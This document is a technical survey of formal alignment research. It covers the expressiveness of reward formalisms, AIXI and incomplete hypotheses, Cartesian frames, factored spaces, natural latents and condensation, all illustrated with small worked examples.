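A robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, starting in either with equal probability. In each room it plays jazz or folk. Its owner wants different music in the two rooms, so she ranks "jazz in the kitchen, folk in the hall" and the reverse joint first, and the two policies with the same music in both rooms joint last.

No Markov reward produces this ranking. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of what it earns in the kitchen and what it earns in the hall. The owner prefers folk in the hall when the kitchen has jazz, so folk in the hall must have a higher reward than jazz. But she prefers jazz in the hall when the kitchen has folk, which requires the opposite. Regularized rewards fail too, because their adjustment also depends only on what the policy does in the current room.

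Three other formalisms can express the ranking:

- A reward machine can remember the last piece and pay 1 whenever the music changes.
- A temporal-logic formula can require that folk always follow jazz and jazz always follow folk.
- A function of the expected total can start from a reward of 1 for jazz in the kitchen or folk in the hall, and −1 for the opposite choices. With a discount of 0.9, the expected totals are 10 and −10 for the two policies she likes and 0 for the others. Taking the absolute value gives 10, 10, 0 and 0.

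Subramani and colleagues adapted this counterexample from work by David Abel and colleagues, who had shown that Markov rewards cannot express it.

### An inspection quota

A customs officer either inspects a lorry or waves it through. His office's only preference is that the probability of an inspection be at least ½. A function of the expected total reward can express this. If an inspection earns a reward of 1 and waving the lorry through earns 0, the expected total reward is the probability p of an inspection, and the function returns 1 when p is at least ½ and 0 otherwise.

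No function of trajectories can express the quota. There are only two trajectories, so such a function assigns a value x to inspection and a value y to waving through, and the policy's expected value is px + (1 − p)y. The office prefers p = 1 to p = 0, which requires x > y, but it is indifferent between p = 1 and p = ½, which requires x = y.

The quota also violates a standard axiom of rationality. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes amount to maximizing expected utility exactly when they satisfy certain axioms. One of these, independence, requires that mixing each of two options with the same third option not change which one is preferred. The office prefers a guaranteed inspection to none. But if a coin toss already makes the officer inspect half the time, the office does not care what he does the other half.

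Subramani and colleagues therefore ask whether there is much to gain from formalisms more expressive than functions of trajectories. There may be, since the quota is a reasonable demand on how an officer works, even though it makes little sense as a preference about a single lorry.

### If only the best policy counted

These impossibility results depend on comparing whole rankings of policies. If a chosen deterministic policy only had to rank first, Markov rewards would succeed in every environment by giving 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. The owner of the music robot could then have jazz in the kitchen and folk in the hall. The customs office could reward every inspection, and the officer would meet the quota by inspecting every lorry.

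Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies because training often stops before it reaches the best one. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for playing jazz in the kitchen and 1 for playing folk in the hall, with a discount of 0.9, the policy that does both earns 10, and the two policies that play the same music everywhere earn 5. Folk in the kitchen and jazz in the hall earns 0, although the owner likes that arrangement just as much as the first. A partly trained robot could easily end up playing jazz in both rooms.

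Some negative results would still hold under the weaker test. Long-run averages still could not make one of two roads to the same town the only optimal choice. Markov rewards could not make a random policy the only optimal one, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well. Regularized rewards can do this by giving the agent a bonus for being unpredictable.

Other papers use different tests and reach different conclusions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below linear temporal logic because they cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. Subramani and colleagues, however, find that neither formalism can express everything the other can. Reward machines cannot rank the watchman's policies as the vault's owner does, but they can put three policies in strict order.

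*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines cannot represent noisy rewards, because each of their outputs is a fixed number. This limitation does not affect the ranking of policies, since replacing a noisy reward with its average leaves every expected total unchanged, but it matters if the machine has to reproduce the rewards an agent actually received.

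### Learning and tractability

Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard it is to optimize an objective in each formalism, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. They conclude that no formalism is both dominant and easy to optimize with current techniques. An engineer has to choose a formalism according to the task, because long-run averages, temporal logic, reward machines, regularized rewards and functions of the expected total cannot replace one another.

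They also warn that several results rely on technicalities, such as allowing functions of any shape or an unlimited number of reward functions. They suggest repeating the comparison with limited precision, fewer reward functions or better-behaved functions, which could change the diagram a good deal. For example, if the function applied to the expected total had to be strictly increasing, it would never change a ranking, and the formalism would be no more expressive than Markov rewards.

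Many methods for learning what people want also assume Markov rewards, and Subramani and colleagues count CIRL among them. A CIRL robot therefore could not represent the wish for different music in two rooms unless the state recorded what the robot had last played. Researchers have made early attempts to learn reward machines, temporal-logic formulas and long-run averages instead.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

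AIXI is an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers all computable hypotheses about its environment and weights each by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Some of these programs stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. AIXI cannot exclude them, because no algorithm can identify all of them.

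The probabilities such a hypothesis assigns can sum to less than 1. For example, it may assign probability 0.3 to the next observation being 0 and 0.5 to it being 1, which leaves 0.2 unassigned.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. They prove that every policy has the same value as in an environment where the missing probability leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0. Under this interpretation, AIXI becomes more and more confident that it will survive, regardless of the real danger, because each new observation is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted its death.

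Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best here, although it would not in an ordinary MDP. Suppose a safe action gives reward 1, a risky action gives reward 2 but has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent first, and the reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always playing safe has value 1, and always taking the risk has value 2/3. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the values become −2 and −1/3, so the risky policy is now better. The ranking reverses because death still counts as 0, which is now better than any reward the agent can receive. Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative.

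### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops predicting may be a poor predictor. They propose reading the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. In the example, the missing 0.2 could then belong to either observation or be split between them, so the probability of a 1 is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. The hypothesis becomes a credal set, and the agent can judge each policy by its worst case.

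The Choquet integral computes this worst case directly. Let f be the payoff and ν(f ≥ b) the probability that the hypothesis assigns to a payoff of at least b. If no payoff is negative, the integral is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

If payoffs can be negative, one adds the integral of ν(f ≥ b) − 1 over all negative b.

Suppose the agent receives 2 if the next observation is 0 and 10 if the next observation is 1. Then ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 2, because the agent is certain to get at least 2. It is 0.5 for b between 2 and 10, and 0 for b above 10. The integral is 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 6. This is also the expected payoff when all the missing probability goes to the worse observation, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

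The death reading gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.6, because the missing 0.2 of probability adds nothing. Scaling up the two probabilities to sum to 1, a common remedy that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, gives 7.

If the lower payoff were 0 instead of 2, the death and ignorance readings would both give 5. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that AIXI's standard value function equals the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. In that case, the worst thing that can follow any history is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as dying.

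The readings can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. In the example with the safe and the risky action, every reward is 1 or 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at each step. The Choquet integral for always taking the risky action is then 4/3 instead of 2/3, which makes the risky policy better than the safe one.

### Utilities that no Choquet integral matches

Under the death reading, a designer can assign any utility to dying after any finite history, provided the utility function is continuous. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a Choquet integral of a non-negative utility is the special case in which dying is worth as much as the worst possible continuation. Every pessimistic value function is therefore also a value function under the death reading. The converse is false, and negative rewards provide a counterexample.

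Suppose every reward is −1 or −2. Under the death reading, dying at once is worth 0, which is better than any infinite history. If a payoff function's Choquet integral gave the same values as the death reading, its payoff for every infinite history would have to equal that history's total discounted reward, because hypotheses with no missing probability rule out any other payoff. The Choquet integral would then give a hypothesis that stops at once the value of the worst history, which has a reward of −2 at every step, instead of 0. Rescaling the payoffs does not help, since the death reading ranks an immediate stop first and the Choquet integral ranks it last.

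The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. If programs can approximate the utility function and the hypothesis from below, they can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This generally fails under the death reading when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter add that existing approximations to AIXI need only a weaker property, so the advantage does not directly improve them. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

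### What a counterexample adds to a catalogue

A gap in a catalogue of translations can mean that no translation exists or that nobody has found one. A counterexample proves that none exists. Subramani and colleagues also give a table for policies that can depend on the whole history, and it leaves about thirty pairs open. Every "no" for stationary policies still holds in this table, because a formalism that cannot rank the stationary policies correctly cannot correctly rank a larger set that includes them. Many "yes" results hold too, because their proofs do not assume stationary policies. Where a proof does assume them, the "yes" may become a "no", as it does in the example of the policy that tosses its coin only once.

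An impossible translation can become possible if the translator may change the environment. If the state in the music example also records what the robot last played, a Markov reward can give 1 for every change of music, though this requires more states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes reward machines as enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into a Markov one, so that standard algorithms can use it. The counterexample thus shows that Markov rewards lack memory, and how many extra states are needed to supply it. Memory does not help with the inspection quota, because the value of a policy would still be an average over trajectories.

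## Looking for direct links between alignment research programs

The reduction of CIRL games to POMDPs connects an alignment formalism to older mathematics. A map from one alignment formalism to another could instead let one research group answer its questions with theorems that another group has proved.

### Cartesian frames as generalised models

Stuart Armstrong's generalised models describe a situation by its features, such as whether there are bears outside. Each model has a set of features, a set of environments (combinations of feature values), and a weight for each environment that works like a probability.

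Armstrong translates a Cartesian frame into a generalised model whose environments are all the triples of a row (an agent option), a column (an environment option) and a world. A triple has positive weight if its row and column lead to its world, and zero weight otherwise.

Armstrong's example is Garrabrant's frame about colours, walks and bears. It has four rows, two columns and eight worlds, so there are 64 triples. Only eight of these, one for each cell of the table, have positive weights, and Armstrong suggests 1/8 for each. If the worlds do not record the colour, there are four worlds and 32 triples, and again eight have a weight of 1/8.

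Two words change their meaning in the translation.

| Word | In the frame | In the generalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The whole set of columns, here bears or no bears | The set of all 64 triples |
| World | An entry in the table, one of eight | Any combination of feature values, at least 64 |

Morphisms between frames also translate. A morphism with a function g on rows and a backward function h on columns becomes a relation that links (a, d, w) to (a′, d′, w′) when g(a) = a′, h(d′) = d and w = w′. Combining two morphisms and then translating gives the same relation as translating each one and then combining the results.

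The translation is not an equivalence, because a frame has no weights. Converting a generalised model to a frame discards them, so a model in which bears are common gives the same frame as one in which they are rare. Converting a frame to a generalised model requires inventing weights, including weights for what the agent will do, which Garrabrant deliberately left out. If a row and a column don't determine a single world, the model has no corresponding frame.

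The weights determine how much a merged row should count, which frames do not specify. If the umbrella table has separate rows for taking the umbrella in each hand, and all six cells have equal weight, merging those two rows gives a row with a total weight of 2/3. The generalised model thus preserves the information that there were two ways to take the umbrella.

Armstrong also argues that every morphism of frames comes from a morphism of generalised models, but his argument has a gap. He starts with weights on the first frame and carries them over to the second along g and h. Any row that g does not reach therefore gets zero weight, but the translation requires a positive weight in every row. For example, the construction fails for the morphism from the two-row umbrella table to the four-row one, which never reaches "take it only in rain". The construction works if g reaches every row of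 the second frame and h reaches every column of the first.

### From frames to factored spaces

Garrabrant developed both Cartesian frames and factored spaces, and he explained how the first led to the second in an interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. A frame assumes that one can vary the agent's option and the environment's option independently. Garrabrant tried to derive this independence from something simpler, and the attempt grew into the theory of factored spaces. He said he hoped to carry much of the work on frames over to factored spaces, but he did not describe a theorem that does so.

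Part of the map is easy to write down. As Shah noted, the agent's option and the environment's option can serve as two factors, and the resulting world is then a variable. The frame then has an order in time, where X is strictly before Y if Y depends on all of X's factors and at least one more.

In the two-row umbrella table, the agent's factor alone determines whether she has the umbrella, and the environment's factor alone determines the weather, so neither is before the other. In the four-row table, where she can respond to the weather, both factors together determine whether she has the umbrella, so the weather is strictly before it.

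In every frame, if an agent observes a set of worlds S that is not settled in advance and controls another set T, then S is strictly before T. Because the agent observes S, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment's factor alone determines S. Because the agent controls T, one row lies entirely inside T and another entirely outside, so T depends on the agent's factor. Observing S also gives the agent a row that follows the first of these if S holds and the second if it does not. In that row, whether the world is in T depends on the column, so T depends on the environment's factor as well. Garrabrant had taken the theorem that no agent controls what it observes as a hint about time, and the two-factor map gives this short proof of the ordering.

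But the order in time does not determine what an agent observes. In both umbrella tables, the environment's factor alone determines the weather, though the person observes the weather only in the four-row table.

Subagents are harder to translate. One of Garrabrant's definitions for frames amounts to saying that C is a subagent of D if, for every column of C, some morphism from C to D sends a column of D to it. In the interview he proposed a counterpart for factored spaces, in which C is a subagent of D if C is structurally independent of the world given D. His example is a team that affects the world only through official channels. If D is the team's official output, someone who knows D learns nothing more about the world from what one member thought or said inside the team.

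Unlike the definition for frames, this definition still holds if we swap C and the world. Suppose Ann and Bob can each ring the same bell. With the bell as the world, Ann's choice is a subagent of the team's joint choice. If we instead treat Ann's choice as the world, the bell is a subagent of the team's joint choice. Filan found this strange and asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would remove the symmetry. Garrabrant replied that it could, but he saw no good reason to add a restriction. He had already conceded that "maybe there's something lossy" in the conversion, and he said factored spaces had left him more confused about how to define an agent.

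### When one agent's concepts determine another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies translation between two agents' concepts. The agents make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables (quantities in a model that nobody observes directly). Each agent's latent variable must be a mediator, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value.

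For example, a factory packs gloves in pairs. Both gloves are red or both are blue, with equal probability, and each has its own random serial number. Let X₁ be the left glove and X₂ the right. The colour is a mediator, because the gloves have nothing else in common. Another agent might think in terms of dye batches, with two batches for each colour, and the batch is also a mediator.

A natural latent is a mediator that one can work out from either observable alone. The colour is a natural latent because either glove shows it, but the batch is not, because a red glove could have come from either of two batches.

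Wentworth and Lorell prove that an agent can be sure its latent variable is a function of whatever mediator the other agent uses if and only if that variable is a natural latent. The agent who thinks in colours has this guarantee, since anyone who knows the batch knows the colour, but the agent who thinks in batches does not.

A natural latent is enough because the other agent's mediator must determine the gloves' colour. Given any value of that mediator, the gloves are independent, yet the two gloves always have the same colour. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the colour must be constant for each value of the mediator.

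For the other direction, the left glove, including its serial number, is a mediator because nothing about it remains uncertain once it is known. The other agent could use either the left glove or the right glove as a latent variable. A latent variable that every mediator determines must therefore be a function of each glove alone.

If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latents determine the other's, so the translation works in both directions. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The agents also have to agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂.

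Many distributions have no exact natural latent. Suppose a pump is equally likely to be working or broken, and two gauges are each right 80 per cent of the time. The pump's condition is a mediator, but neither reading determines it. Every combination of readings can occur, so anything one can work out from each reading alone must be a constant, and a constant does not explain why the gauges tend to agree.

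Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow errors, which they measure by entropy. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a known fact has 0. One gauge reading leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the pump's condition, so the condition is a poor natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of a hundred readings of the same pump, either batch leaves almost no uncertainty about its condition.

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, almost three times the actual figure of about 0.04 bits. The bound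 gets looser as the number of observables grows, which is why they suggest treating a thousand rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

### Notebooks and tags

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also concerns when different agents will arrive at the same concepts. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) sees a strong resemblance between this theory and Wentworth's work, but a condensation can contain many latent variables at once.

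Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks all her questions together, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The cost is the total amount of text fetched.

In the mathematical version, the questions become the given variables ("givens") and the notebooks become latent variables ("latents"). Each latent contributes to certain givens, and the latents that contribute to a given must together determine it. The conditioned score of a set of givens is the sum of the entropies of all latents that contribute to at least one of them, with each entropy conditioned on the latents with more inclusive tags. This score is never lower than the joint entropy of the givens. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set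 of givens.

If the gloves' serial numbers each have ten binary digits, the colour has 1 bit of entropy and each serial number has 10 bits.

| Arrangement | Left glove | Right glove | Both gloves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in a shared notebook, serial numbers in separate ones | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| Everything in one shared notebook | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| One notebook for each glove, colour written in both | 11 | 11 | 22 |
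| **Joint entropy, the lowest possible score** | 11 | 11 | 21 |

Only the arrangement with a shared notebook for the colour is perfect. Using one notebook per question wastes one bit when someone asks about both gloves, although a commenter on Demski's review claimed that this is always perfect. If visitors only ever asked about one glove at a time, one notebook per question would do just as well as the shared-notebook arrangement. The theory therefore depends on people asking several questions at once, an assumption that Demski finds hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. He also notes that the score doesn't account for the amount of computation required.

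Eisenstat's main result is that two good condensations of the same givens must approximately correspond. For any set of givens, each condensation has a group of latents that contribute to every given in the set, and possibly to others. If both condensations are perfect, the correspondence is exact, and each of these groups determines the other.

The theorem has to compare bundles because single latents can differ. Suppose someone writes the serial numbers of red gloves backwards. The arrangement is still perfect, since a clerk who has fetched the shared notebook knows the colour and can reverse the digits. The old and new notebooks for the left glove determine each other only when combined with the colour.

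Real data will rarely allow a perfect condensation. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, defines a looser notion, almost perfect condensation, in which a large enough share of the givens that a latent contributes to must nearly determine it. He states without proof that the latents of two such condensations pair one to one if their sets of tags are different enough. Without that condition, a small set of latents in one condensation should still determine each latent in the other.

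His worked example has many dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of one roll each of two dice. The shared latents are the biases of the dice. He would like less artificial examples and doubts that this notion will suit many natural ones, such as the colours at different points of a scene. He also says that the definition has no clear relation to the scores the theory began with.

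### What connects the two theories of concepts

Every natural latent gives a condensation. Let the natural latent Λ contribute to every given, and let each given also have a notebook of its own that contains the given itself. For any set T of givens, the conditioned score is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) = H(Λ) + H(X_T | Λ) = H(Λ, X_T) = H(X_T),

where H is entropy, X_T stands for all the givens in T, and the sum runs over those givens. The first step holds because Λ is a mediator, and the last because any one given determines Λ. The score equals the joint entropy, so the condensation is perfect.

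The converse is false. Suppose the factory adds a scarf to each pair of gloves. All three items have the same colour, and the gloves also share a size, which varies independently of the colour. A perfect condensation has a notebook for the colour with all three tags, one for the size with the gloves' two tags, and one for each serial number. But the three items have no natural latent. Anything that can be learned from each item alone can depend only on the colour, and the colour does not explain why the gloves have the same size.

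A weaker relation holds in this direction. The latents that contribute to more than one given always form a mediator, and the givens still determine it if any one of them is left out. Here the mediator is the colour and size together. Any two of the three items determine it, but the scarf alone does not. If no information is shared by only some of the givens, the latent that contributes to all of them is a natural latent in the full sense. Small errors on one side of these results lead to small errors on the other. Eisenstat's theorem also implies, as a special case, that two natural latents determine each other.

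So condensation is the more general theory, but it also has limits. For example, no perfect condensation exists for two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they agree. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit, and any two have a joint entropy of 2 bits, as do all three. In a perfect condensation, leaving out one variable would not change the score, so no latent could contribute to just one variable. Going from two variables to one would lower the score by 1 bit, so each pair would need a 1-bit latent that contributes only to that pair. Those three latents would total 3 bits, but the total has to be 2, so the latent shared by all three variables would need an entropy of −1 bit, which is impossible.

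The two theories also differ in what a description includes. Demski believes natural latents leave out whatever belongs to a single variable, such as a serial number, whereas a condensation must include it. He reports that Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. But Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this disagreement, since it also gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to translation.

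### Condensations as factored spaces

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists natural latents, condensation and factored spaces under one research agenda, and Eisenstat is a coauthor of *Factored Space Models*. This overlap does not establish a map between the formalisms, but in one case a map between condensations and factored spaces follows from the definitions.

The simple score of a set of givens adds up the latents' entropies without conditioning. A condensation is simply perfect if even this score equals the joint entropy of the givens for every set. The latents must then be independent, because the entropies of dependent variables add up to more than their joint entropy. They can therefore serve as the factors of a factored space. Each given must also determine every latent that contributes to it, since otherwise its score would exceed its entropy. In the factored space, the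 history of a given is exactly the set of latents that contribute to it.

A map in the other direction starts with a factored space in which each variable of interest determines all the factors in its history. It gives each factor a notebook tagged with the variables whose histories contain that factor, and the result is a simply perfect condensation. The two maps are inverses if we ignore the labels of values and merge factors that belong to the same histories.

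This equivalence covers only variables that are bundles of factors, the same restriction Bostock found when he tried to turn factored spaces back into Bayes nets. It also excludes condensations whose latents depend on one another, as they would if red gloves had a smaller range of serial numbers than blue ones.

Both theories explain a dependence between variables by something the variables share. Neither can therefore fit the example of two coins and their agreement, in which each coin is independent of each of the other two variables but not of the two together. This example is the one-bit version of the encrypted message.

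### Links through a third formalism

An assistance game can be turned into a factored space by first writing it as a causal graph. The graph for the office-supplies game with three possible values of θ has an arrow from θ to the human's batch and another from her batch to the robot's. The map from causal graphs to factored spaces then produces one factor for θ, one for the human's batch under each value of θ, and one for the robot's batch after each possible human batch. The resulting space has seven factors with three values each, or 3⁷ = 2,187 points.

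Each point contains a value of θ and a complete rule for each player. The human's three factors have 27 combinations, one for each rule that the coordinator in the POMDP reduction can prescribe for her. The map turns a policy pair into a probability distribution on the players' factors and preserves the pair's expected reward. But the factored space does not specify which factors belong to the human and which to the robot, or that the goal is a high reward. Solving the game requires adding this information back.

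The most direct map from factored spaces to infra-Bayesian beliefs loses independence, which is the main thing factored spaces represent. Suppose an agent knows that two coins are independent but knows nothing about their biases. The natural translation is the set of all distributions under which the coins are independent. This set contains "both certainly heads" and "both certainly tails". A credal set must also contain every mixture of its members, and in an equal mixture of these two the coins always match, so they are not independent. The set contains every certain outcome, and every distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so the smallest credal set containing it is the set of all distributions.

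The map preserves the worst-case value of each bet but not the independence. Another map might preserve the independence by recording the factors separately from the credal set.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant developed with several colleagues before his work on frames, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It uses a betting market, as does Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for robust decisions, but this similarity does not make the two theories translatable. Garrabrant told Filan that Demski builds on logical induction more than anyone else, while he himself had gone back to ask what time is, because logical induction takes time as given. That question led to factored spaces. A direct translation would be difficult because a factored space starts from a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas a logical inductor has to set its probabilities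 before it has determined which combinations of statements are possible.
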